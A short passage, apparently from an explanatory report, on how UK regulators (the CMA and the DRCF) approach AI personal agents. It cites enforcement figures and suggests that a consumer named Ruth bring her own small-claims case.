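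Other regulators are involved because agents also handle personal data and money. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) covers how existing law applies to personal agents. It is a joint statement by the CMA and the regulators for finance, data protection and communications. In November the DRCF (2026) also wrote to ministers about what the regulators expect from companies launching these agents.

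The CMA does not act for individuals, and the sums so far are modest. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that the CMA ordered just over £2.3 million in redress and imposed £11.8 million in fines between April and mid-October 2026. If 5,000 British customers each had a £700 recovery bill, they would need £3.5 million, more than all the redress ordered in that period. Ruth should report the problem to the CMA but bring her own case, which in England can go through the small claims track if she claims no more than £10,000.
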